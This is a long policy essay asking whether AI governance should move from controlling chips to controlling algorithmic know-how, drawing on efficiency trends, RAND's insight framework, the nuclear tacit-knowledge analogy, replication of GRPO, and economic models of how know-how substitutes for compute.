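# Should AI governance move from controlling chips to controlling algorithmic know-how?

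## The proposal and its background

Compute governance means steering AI development through computing power, or compute. Governments track AI chips and the computing done on them, require reports on that computing, cap it, or deny access to it. It is governments' main tool for governing the most advanced AI systems. The European Union imposes extra requirements on models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. This has led to a proposal to shift governance effort from chips toward algorithmic know-how, meaning the techniques, recipes, code and skill that let a developer build better AI from the same compute and data. The proposal also covers model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone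 with the weights and enough chips can run the model without training it.

### Why chips came first

An AI system needs data, algorithms and compute, along with people who know how to combine them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why compute is the easiest of these to govern. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of specialized chips in a data center that draws a lot of power. The computing operations can be counted, so a regulator can set a numerical threshold in a rule. Sellers can withhold chips from buyers. A few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the production of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so a government with authority over those firms can regulate most of the supply.

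Algorithms and trained models are much harder to control than chips. Sastry and colleagues call them "easily shareable, non-rivalrous intangible goods". A copy costs almost nothing to make, and the original holder keeps everything they had before. The standard case for compute governance is therefore also a case against the proposal, which would shift governance from the input that governments control most easily to one they control badly. Anyone who recommends that shift has to show that chip controls have weakened enough to justify it.

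Current rules, which Ansari (2026) surveys in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rely only partly on the properties of chips. European law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above a set size, until a new order revoked it in January 2025. US export rules of October 2022 and October 2023 cover advanced chips and the equipment for making them. In the jurisdictions Ansari reviews, no one independently checks the compute figures that developers report.

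### What efficiency does to a threshold

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, define compute efficiency as the relation between the money a developer spends on training compute and the performance of the resulting model. It improves when chips perform more operations per dollar, a figure that has doubled about every two years for machine learning chips, and when better algorithms get more performance from each operation. Only the second kind of improvement is called algorithmic progress. Together, the two can reduce costs very quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

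If training a model to a given capability takes 10^26 operations today, and that number falls by a factor of r each year, it will take 10^26 / r^t operations after t years.

| Yearly fall in requirements | After one year | After two years | Time to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | about 25 months |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | about 7 months |

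Cheaper chips would lower the cost further. If the price of an operation halves over the same two years, a run that costs $100 million today would then cost about $5.6 million at the threefold rate and $500,000 at the tenfold rate.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes two ways a limit on training compute weakens as models take less compute to train. First, a dangerous model can eventually be trained within the limit on clusters that inspectors monitor, so the government has to lower the limit. Later, the same model can be trained on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. By the time a single consumer graphics card is enough, Barnett thinks, compute-based governance would probably be infeasible.

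Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports that the company, which builds coding agents, matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone may download, with about a fiftieth of the training compute. That run used around half the compute GPT-3 took in 2020 and cost roughly $500,000. A run ten times larger, costing about $4 million, then beat every open base model at predicting text. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, so even the larger run used roughly 1.5 × 10^24, well under the European threshold.

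### How fast requirements are falling

The older estimates are fairly consistent. For image classifiers, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. For language models, the usual estimate is a halving about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (Ho and colleagues, 2024), or an efficiency gain of a little under threefold a year. Barnett cites estimates of the general rate from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, so the older rate is at the bottom of the range.

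A range that wide complicates rule-writing because the difference compounds. Over two years, the low figure means a ninefold fall and the high one a 3,600-fold fall. There may also be no single rate to find. Progress tends to come in jumps, when somebody invents a new architecture or training method, and many methods help more at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a technique saves about 10% on a run of 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. People measuring small runs and people measuring large ones would then correctly report different rates for the same invention.

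Even at the low estimate, with algorithmic efficiency improving threefold a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold in two years. A fixed compute threshold could then miss models with the capabilities it was set to catch.

Figures for falling prices often appear in the same discussions, but they measure the cost of running models rather than the compute needed to train them. That cost depends on chips, model size and sellers' pricing as well as on methods. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates, which vary widely. Prices per unit of text at fixed performance may have fallen 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the performance level, while the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. For governance, running costs affect who can use a capability once a model exists, while training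 compute affects who can create it.

The newest evidence concerns pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a very large body of text, and the loss measures how far off its predictions are on text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's loss record for models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) conceded that the release gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position and judged shared safety measures more urgent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

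This does not mean that algorithmic progress became seven times faster, because loss also falls when a developer trains with more compute, and separating the two effects requires knowing how much compute each model used. gw (2026), in a comment in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used the larger clusters it had built in the meantime. The flat stretch beforehand fits that explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz also says the shape may be partly an artifact, since the test sample is small and OpenAI changed how it splits text into units during that period.

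Loss is an incomplete measure too. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practice tasks and learn from the results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Developers were learning a great deal about how to build better AI during years when the loss curve was nearly flat. So the METR calculation is good evidence that pretraining sped up in 2026, but weak evidence about the rate of algorithmic progress in either period.

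### Who gains from efficiency

Falling requirements help everyone who trains models, including the leading developers. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors reach it. The performance effect is that the same money buys more performance, so the best-funded actors get further than before.

If a leader trains with 10^26 operations and a follower with 10^25, and training methods then become ten times as efficient for both, the follower reaches the leader's old level. The leader reaches a level on the same chips that would have taken 10^27 operations under the old methods, so the gap between them is still tenfold.

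There is good evidence for the access effect. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the most capable systems by a year or less. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz use "critical period" for the time between a leader first reaching a capability and many poorer groups reproducing it. They expect this period to be short, even if leaders never share their models.

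The performance effect, as Pilz and colleagues model it, assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, but leading developers have raised theirs quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, according to the same list. Methods that work better at scale, as in Davidson's example, would favor the leader further.

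Other conditions favor followers. If a task has a performance ceiling, the leader reaches it and the others catch up, as happened long ago with recognizing handwritten digits. A lead may also be of little use against certain dangers. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still cannot easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker model.

The first premise of the proposal, that efficiency weakens chip controls, therefore holds much more clearly for absolute capability than for a lead over rivals. Chip controls meant to keep a fixed dangerous capability out of many hands will fail on a schedule set by the yearly rates above. But they can still preserve much of a government's lead over another state, because the rival still has fewer chips. The dispute over the European threshold reflects these different aims. Ansari notes a recommendation to raise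 it to 10^26 because frontier runs keep growing, which makes sense if the rule is meant to follow the frontier. On Barnett's reasoning, a limit meant to catch a fixed danger has to come down as efficiency rises.

The model by Pilz and colleagues also assumes that every actor benefits equally from better methods, which the proposal is meant to change. If leaders or governments could keep methods from spreading, the access effect would slow, while the performance effect would continue for whoever held those methods.

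### The argument in five premises

Written out, the case for turning to know-how has five premises.

1. Efficiency weakens chip controls. As requirements fall, more actors reach a given capability with chips that nobody tracks or withholds.
2. Know-how becomes the scarce input. What separates developers who can build advanced AI from those who cannot is, more and more, knowledge of methods.
3. Governments and developers can contain know-how long enough to matter. Secrecy does not have to be permanent, but the delay must be long enough for someone to use.
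4. One state's restriction works though others publish.
5. The benefits exceed the costs, including the costs to science, safety research and public oversight.

Someone who accepts the first premise could just as well conclude that governments should tighten chip controls, with lower thresholds and monitoring of smaller clusters. The step from weaker chip controls to controls on knowledge requires the other four premises.

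How strong the premises must be depends on the version of the proposal. The mildest version adds know-how controls to chip controls, and it requires only that the new controls cause some useful delay without unacceptable drawbacks. A stronger version moves most governance effort to know-how, which requires that additional effort achieve more there than in chip tracking or export enforcement. The strongest version replaces chip controls altogether, and it works only if chips matter so little that leaving them unmonitored would do almost no harm.

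Barnett, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defends a version of the mildest conclusion, in a plan that still centers on tracking chips. Under the plan, which is modeled on a proposed international agreement, governments would prohibit training above a compute threshold, gather AI chips into monitored data centers, and restrict research that increases general AI capabilities. Barnett argues that governments will likely need some restriction on such research to restrain AI for more than a few months, and considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

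Others accept the diagnosis but propose different responses. Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic progress among the limits of compute governance, but still see compute as the better point of intervention. Heim and Pilz recommend building defenses during the critical period and closely overseeing the largest developers, who will usually encounter new dangers first. Where governments need more time, they suggest limiting irresponsible actors' access to compute. Ansari sees the narrowing window as a reason to develop hardware measures quickly. Metering built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to deploy widely, which is roughly as long as chip manufacturing may stay concentrated enough for such measures to work.

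## What counts as algorithmic know-how

Three of the five premises are about know-how, and whether they hold depends on what the word covers. The fullest definition is in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND. It defines algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that "materially improve" the efficiency, performance or deployability of AI systems. The definition covers both the idea and its practical implementation.

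### Three classes and what they leave out

RAND sorts insights by the stage at which a developer uses them. Training insights change how a developer builds the base model. One example is the discovery that many developers could have trained better models with the same amount of compute by making the models smaller and training them on more data.

Post-training insights improve an existing base model, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly.

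Inference and deployment insights make a finished model faster, more capable or cheaper to run. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, which can be faster than having the large model produce every word.

The classes overlap. RAND lists prompting a model to reason step by step under both post-training and inference. It lists distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, under both training and inference. A law that treated the classes differently would be hard to apply to these techniques.

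The definition excludes chips, model weights and raw datasets. It includes methods of cleaning and selecting data, but not the data they produce, such as a filtered collection of text. Someone who steals that collection gets much of the benefit of the filtering method without learning how it works.

General knowledge that is already public also doesn't count, unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation. This excludes most of the techniques RAND uses to illustrate its classes, because they come from published papers. An insight can be controlled only between its discovery and its publication. A regulator would also struggle to list the controlled items, because a public list precise enough to enforce would reveal many of them.

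### What makes an insight easy or hard to hold

Four properties determine how well a developer can protect an insight.

| Property | Easier to hold | Harder to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A large engineering system | A trick that takes a few sentences to explain |
| People who need it | A small research team | Engineers and support staff across the company |
| Medium | One confidential document | Code, slides, chat messages and many people's memories |
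| Visibility from outside | A training trick that leaves no trace in the product | A feature that users notice and rivals can work out |

How much a rival would want the insight also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how easily the insight carries over to other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it gives its holder an advantage before others find or obtain it or a better method replaces it. Some insights last only weeks, and others may last years.

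Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their workshop said that something as important as attention, the central mechanism in modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Of the 20 participants, most worked in security and only one was listed as an expert in AI research, so their judgment is better evidence of how secrets leak than of how much a listener could do with one.

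### One method in four forms

A method can exist as an idea, a written recipe, working code and tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, is an example.

The idea fits in a sentence: have the model answer the same question many times, and reinforce the answers that did better than the average of the group. The recipe adds a formula. If r is the reward for one answer, its advantage A is

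A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model answers a question 16 times and gets four right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A complete recipe must also specify how many questions to use per step, how much one step may change the model, and what to do with answers that run too long.

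Working code specifies every detail that a written recipe leaves open. Tacit knowledge lets an engineer look at the logs of a failing run and guess why it is failing. A thief can copy the code, steal the document or get an employee to talk, so protecting one form of know-how does little to protect the others. This is why the RAND framework, which describes five levels of security, does not match particular controls to particular types of insight.

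### The argument from nuclear weapons

If much of a method is tacit, a rival who steals the documents gets only part of it. The best-known evidence for this comes from the history of the atomic bomb, which MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi examine in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They argue that people can copy explicit knowledge but have to re-create tacit knowledge, unless they work for a long time alongside someone who has it. Re-creating it may be no easier than creating it was.

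In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, and many of its hardest problems had turned out to be in engineering. That year Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist spying for the Soviet Union, handed over a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet team set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the original had taken. Britain had sent more than twenty people to Los Alamos, yet its own attempt to copy the bomb took five years and produced a different design.

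MacKenzie concedes that these durations are inconclusive, because each country also had to produce its own plutonium or uranium and nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, could draw on the national stock of these materials and on Los Alamos's documents, and its first two tests in 1953 still failed. But its designers had deliberately tried a new kind of core, so the failures are weak evidence about how hard copying is. A later Livermore experiment, described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, suggests that public information can be enough to design a bomb. Three physicists who knew nothing about weapons were asked to produce a credible design from unclassified sources alone, and they succeeded, though they did not have to do the casting, machining and testing that gave the Soviet and British teams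 so much trouble.

*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Dennis in a CIA journal, concludes that a weapons program without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it. That would be enough for the third premise, which requires only a useful delay. Dennis also warns that tacit knowledge can become standardized. For example, the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but laboratories now buy a machine instead.

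### How far the argument holds for software

MacKenzie uses computer programs as an example of something much easier to copy than to create. A second laboratory with the same code and similar chips can repeat most of what the first one did. It doesn't face a problem like the British team's, whose explosive lenses shrank unevenly in their casts. A failed training run wastes chip time, but it leaves logs, and the engineers can try again.

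Code does not remove the need for judgment. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi report that American weapons designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines and still insisted that they needed human judgment. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a weapons program only approximates an explosion, whereas a training program produces the actual model.

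*DAPO* (2025) describes a direct test from early 2025, in which researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong tried to match DeepSeek's reasoning results. They started from the same 32-billion-parameter open-weight model that DeepSeek had used in one of its experiments. Using plain GRPO, they reached 30% accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American school students, compared with DeepSeek's 47%.

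Their run had several faults. The model's answers to a question became nearly identical, so it stopped exploring alternatives. The standard penalty for exceeding the length limit also applied to sound reasoning. As the researchers added fixes one by one, the score rose from 30% to 36%, 38%, 41%, 42% and finally 50%, in half the training steps DeepSeek had used.

The last fix, which added eight points, follows from the GRPO formula. If all 16 answers to a question are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The researchers therefore discarded such questions and drew new ones until the batch was full.

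Knowledge missing from DeepSeek's paper therefore slowed copying, but for less than two months. Much of it may never have been tacit, since *DAPO* suggests that DeepSeek left out critical details. The DAPO researchers released their fixes, code and data, so the next team did not have to rediscover the fixes. This is only one case, and a large technology company did the copying. A group with fewer chips and less experience might have needed far longer.

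*What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026), a study of automated paper reproduction, defines tacit knowledge as the decisions that a paper leaves out but that people or programs can recover from related code or by running experiments. Tacit knowledge in this sense is much easier to acquire than knowledge nobody can put into words.

Research judgment may be harder to copy. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) cites Collins and Thorne's argument that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using knowledge formed in conversation within small, closed expert groups, which language models cannot currently reach. But *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) shows that language models can infer tacit knowledge from experts' decisions and turn it into steps for novices. Both could be right, because only some expert judgment can be inferred from decisions,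 and the rest is passed on only in conversation.

### Hard cases

Attention lets a language model weigh the earlier words in a text when it predicts the next one. Its core is a single line:

softmax(QK^T / √d) V

Q holds a query for each word, K holds a label for each word to match against the queries, V holds the content each word contributes, and d is the length of a label. The softmax function turns the match scores into weights that add up to one. When attention-based models were new, they would easily have met RAND's definition and been very hard to keep secret, but they are now public and no longer meet it.

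In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published microgpt, a file of about 200 lines that trains and runs a small language model of this kind. *MicroGPT Demystifying LLMs* recounts that Karpathy called the file "the complete algorithm" and everything else "just efficiency". The proposal to control know-how is about that efficiency. Nobody could train a frontier model with those 200 lines in any reasonable time, and a government might still hope to contain the methods that would make such training practical.

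The knowledge that a method works is a borderline case, because it is not strictly a technique. OpenAI withheld the details when it introduced o1, its first reasoning model, but the announcement showed rivals that training such models was worth pursuing. RAND counts the concept of reasoning models among the insights that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. Nuclear tests also showed other countries what was possible. MacKenzie notes that Britain's 1952 test weakened the French belief that only a superpower could build a bomb. A company cannot sell a product while hiding that it works. For the details of training reasoning models, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) now treats R1's pipeline as the standard reference.

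A training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines is too long to memorize or explain in conversation, and it may depend on one company's data center. But its size offers little protection against electronic theft. At 40 characters a line, 50,000 lines come to about 2 megabytes, small enough to email. By comparison, R1's 671 billion parameters would take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each.

RAND excludes published weights from know-how but notes that they can reveal some of the innovations behind a model. DeepSeek released R1's weights along with code for running the model, so anyone can study its architecture, including how it uses only 37 billion of its parameters at a time. *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the company withheld the training data and the fine-tuning code. Open weights therefore reveal much of a model's design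 but far less about how its developer trained it, and a rule that covered only know-how would not cover their release.

### What a thief gains

Whoever steals a frontier model's weights can use the model immediately. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes an example that runs the model on 16 Nvidia H800 chips with a few commands. But the stolen model doesn't improve, so it falls behind as developers build better ones.

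A stolen insight can improve every model its holder trains afterwards, even though the insight itself is not a model the holder can run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a rival obtaining RLHF before its inventors published it. The rival could then have made each of its own language models much more useful. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, an insight that doubles it is worth about seven and a half months of progress. The holder keeps that lead until others learn the method or a better one replaces it.

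The holder of an algorithmic insight needs chips, data and engineers to use it. If an insight doubles the effect of each operation, a group that can run 10^22 operations would get the effect of 2 × 10^22, still less than a tenth of what GPT-3 took in 2020. The group could, however, sell the insight to someone better equipped.

Training insights therefore matter most in the hands of rival states and large companies. Post-training and inference insights can also help small groups, who can apply them cheaply to open-weight models. A government worried about small groups would especially want to contain these two classes, but they include some of the hardest insights to contain. For example, one person can explain a new prompt format to another in a few sentences.

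## Whether know-how replaces compute or depends on it

The second premise, that know-how is becoming the scarce input, depends partly on how much a rival state needs chips to profit from an insight. If know-how and chips are what economists call substitutes, a rival can use better methods to make up for missing chips, and a government that withholds chips has to guard methods too. If they are complements, a rival short of chips gains little from each new method, and chips remain the better thing to withhold.

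### A worked example

A standard formula from economics, the constant-elasticity production function, covers both cases:

Y = (0.5K^r + 0.5C^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is the capability of the models a developer can build, K is its know-how and C is its compute. The leading developer has K = 1 and C = 1, so Y = 1. The number r sets how easily one input replaces the other, and economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1 − r). Know-how and compute are complements if s is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

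Suppose a rival knows everything the leader knows (K = 1) but has a tenth of the compute (C = 0.1).

| | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's output (leader = 1) | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Effect of doubling its know-how | +5% | +41% | +73% |
| Effect of doubling its compute | +83% | +41% | +21% |
| Effect of halving its know-how | −8% | −29% | −40% |
| Effect of halving its compute | −48% | −29% | −14% |
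| Know-how it needs to match the leader | no amount is enough | 10 | 2.8 |

The first column is easy to check by hand. At s = 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/C), so the rival's output is 1/(0.5 + 5). Doubling know-how reduces the 0.5 to 0.25, which barely changes the sum, whereas doubling compute reduces the 5 to 2.5.

Chip controls are therefore effective if compute and know-how are complements, and know-how controls are effective if they are substitutes. As the last row shows, unlimited know-how would raise this rival only from 0.18 to 0.2 at s = 0.5 (complements). At s = 2 (substitutes), the rival could match the leader with somewhat less than three times the leader's know-how.

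When know-how and compute are complements, restricting whichever input is scarcer for a rival has the larger effect. For a rival with plenty of chips and poor methods (K = 0.1, C = 1), the figures for know-how and compute swap places, and know-how controls have a large effect. Know-how controls therefore become more useful if many chips get past chip controls.

Much writing on AI progress uses a simpler measure, "effective compute", which multiplies the quality of a developer's algorithms by its physical compute. A tenfold better method then counts the same as ten times the chips, for every developer and at every scale. This is the s = 1 case, in which the formula becomes the square root of K × C. Effective compute therefore can't be used to show that methods can replace chips, because anyone who calculates it has already assumed that they can.

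If insights help big developers proportionally more than small ones, that is a sign that know-how and compute are complements. When they are complements (s = 0.5), doubling know-how raises the leader's output by 33% and the rival's by 5%. When they are substitutes (s = 2), it raises the leader's output by 46% and the rival's by 73%.

The compute a developer needs to use an insight can differ greatly from the compute needed to discover it.

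### Using an insight

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide algorithmic advances into two groups. Compute-independent advances help about equally at all scales of compute, while compute-dependent ones help little, or even hurt, until the developer has a lot of compute. The researchers measure each advance by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given performance divided by the compute the new method needs to reach it.

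One analysis of published results estimates a gain of 20 to 50 times for the Transformer, the attention-based design behind modern language models. Its estimates are 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each word, and 4.8 to 7 times for sparse attention, in which each word attends to only some of the earlier ones. The analysis classes all three as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances it lists are smaller, at about 1.7 times each for rotary embeddings, which encode word order, and layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range.

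They then tested some of these techniques on two small language models.

| Technique | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster attention program | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |

Sparse attention wasted compute in the smaller model and made little difference to compute efficiency in the larger one. The theory predicts this trend, but the tests never reached a scale at which sparse attention saved compute. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent techniques also changed with scale, falling by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline continued, it would suggest that know-how substitutes for compute. These tests are weak evidence about any particular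 technique, because they covered only two model sizes and stopped training at about a twelfth of the usual length.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines an estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed well-known improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the move to the Transformer itself, raised it by a factor of 7.9, compared with 21.7 if the separate gains had multiplied. Adding published estimates for untested techniques still left the total below 100.

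The researchers found the missing gains when they varied the scale. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word after another, at sizes ranging from 1.6 million parameters up to 20–29 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the two curves to 2023 training runs, at about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, gave a 352-fold gain from the Transformer alone. Using smaller models and more data contributed another 3.7-fold gain at that scale, and everything else contributed 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold. The first two gains depend on scale and account for 88% of the total, measured logarithmically.

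At 10^16 operations, the same reconstruction gives a gain of only about 20 times for the whole period, which is less than chips improved in a decade. Developers with very little compute got most of their progress from hardware, while those at the frontier got thousands of times more out of each operation. This pattern suggests that algorithmic know-how and compute are complements.

How strongly it does so is less clear. If the slope is even between those two scales, the gain falls by slightly more than half with each tenfold cut in compute. A state with a tenth of the leader's compute would still have become more than a thousand times as efficient as it was with 2012 methods. Its smaller gain would add to the disadvantage of having fewer chips, but it would be far better placed than a hobbyist. The table's s = 0.5 column, in which more know-how is nearly worthless to such a rival, therefore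 looks too extreme.

The result also depends on a long extrapolation from tiny models. Gundlach and colleagues did not study anything after 2023, including reasoning models, which they cite as equivalent to another tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The estimate they set out to explain is still 6.5 times the product. Better data could fill some of that gap, but nobody has established whether it helps more at large scale.

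### Discovering an insight

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute past discoveries took. It covers 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their predecessors. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations behind all the experiments reported in the original paper and estimated the computing capacity of the hardware used.

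The total number of operations is often small. The experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight graphics chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations because they only rearranged the same arithmetic to run faster. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training over many chips, required a cluster with almost 600 times the capacity of the Transformer team's machine.

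Barnett then simulated compute caps by counting how many of the innovations would have fit under a given limit. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have excluded about half of them, as would a cap of eight Nvidia H100 chips. Both limits are extraordinarily strict. The simulation probably overstates their effect, because researchers working under a cap would have economized on compute. Barnett concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

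There are two reasons to think discovery takes more compute than this. First, the papers report only what worked. They leave out failed attempts, the earlier research each innovation built on, and later tests at larger scale, and the list excludes anything leading companies kept secret. Second, among innovations that took a meaningful number of operations, the number of operations used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median will be 10^24 operations in 2028, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. That would put discovery out of reach for most universities but not for a large Chinese company.

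Discovery also includes recognizing that an idea is good. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an insight whose benefits grow with scale can look mediocre in a small experiment, so limits on compute can prevent researchers from recognizing its value. In the Sanderson tests, sparse attention looked worth dropping at 50 million parameters, yet DeepSeek later built its V4 models around a version of it. But eight chips were enough to show that the Transformer, the clearest example of a scale-dependent insight, was better than what came before.

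*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) comes closest to measuring s. It estimates the elasticity between research compute and researchers, which describes how developers produce know-how, not how know-how and compute combine in a finished model. The paper uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, firms should raise compute per employee by s percent.

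The first specification gives an elasticity of substitution (s) of 2.58, so compute and researchers look like strong substitutes. The second gives −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra compute.

The two results differ because they measure compute differently. The first is based on raw operations. These became far cheaper relative to wages, and firms bought so many more of them that compute took a growing share of spending, as expected if compute can substitute for labor. The second is based on experiments near the size of the current frontier model. If the price of an operation halves while frontier models grow tenfold, one such experiment costs five times as much. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet firms still spent a growing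 share of their money on experiments, as expected if they cannot do without them.

Which specification is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, which the data cannot settle. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute for most firms and years, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every firm in every year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by construction, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because of it. The first estimate is also uncertain. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89, just on the complements side, with a different way of calculating compute prices. In later economic models, including *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) and *Efficiency vs Capability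 in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a shortage of experimental compute could still hold research back.

If AI research depends heavily on compute, withholding chips slows a rival's discoveries as well as its training runs. If researchers can largely make up for a lack of compute, a country with many good ones can keep producing its own know-how, and neither chip controls nor American secrecy would stop it.

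### DeepSeek's record

People who argue that know-how can replace chips usually cite DeepSeek. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the company trained V3, released in December 2024, in 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Meta used about eleven times as many GPU-hours (30.84 million, on H100s) to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as V3 or worse.

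Much of DeepSeek V3's efficiency came from a mixture-of-experts design, which activates 37 billion parameters at a time, while Llama uses all of its 405 billion for every word. Researchers had applied that idea to language models by 2017. Most of the know-how behind V3, the most famous case of Chinese efficiency, was in papers published by other people. Of the 17 innovations Barnett catalogued for the model, DeepSeek had developed five, even though companies tend to cite their own work.

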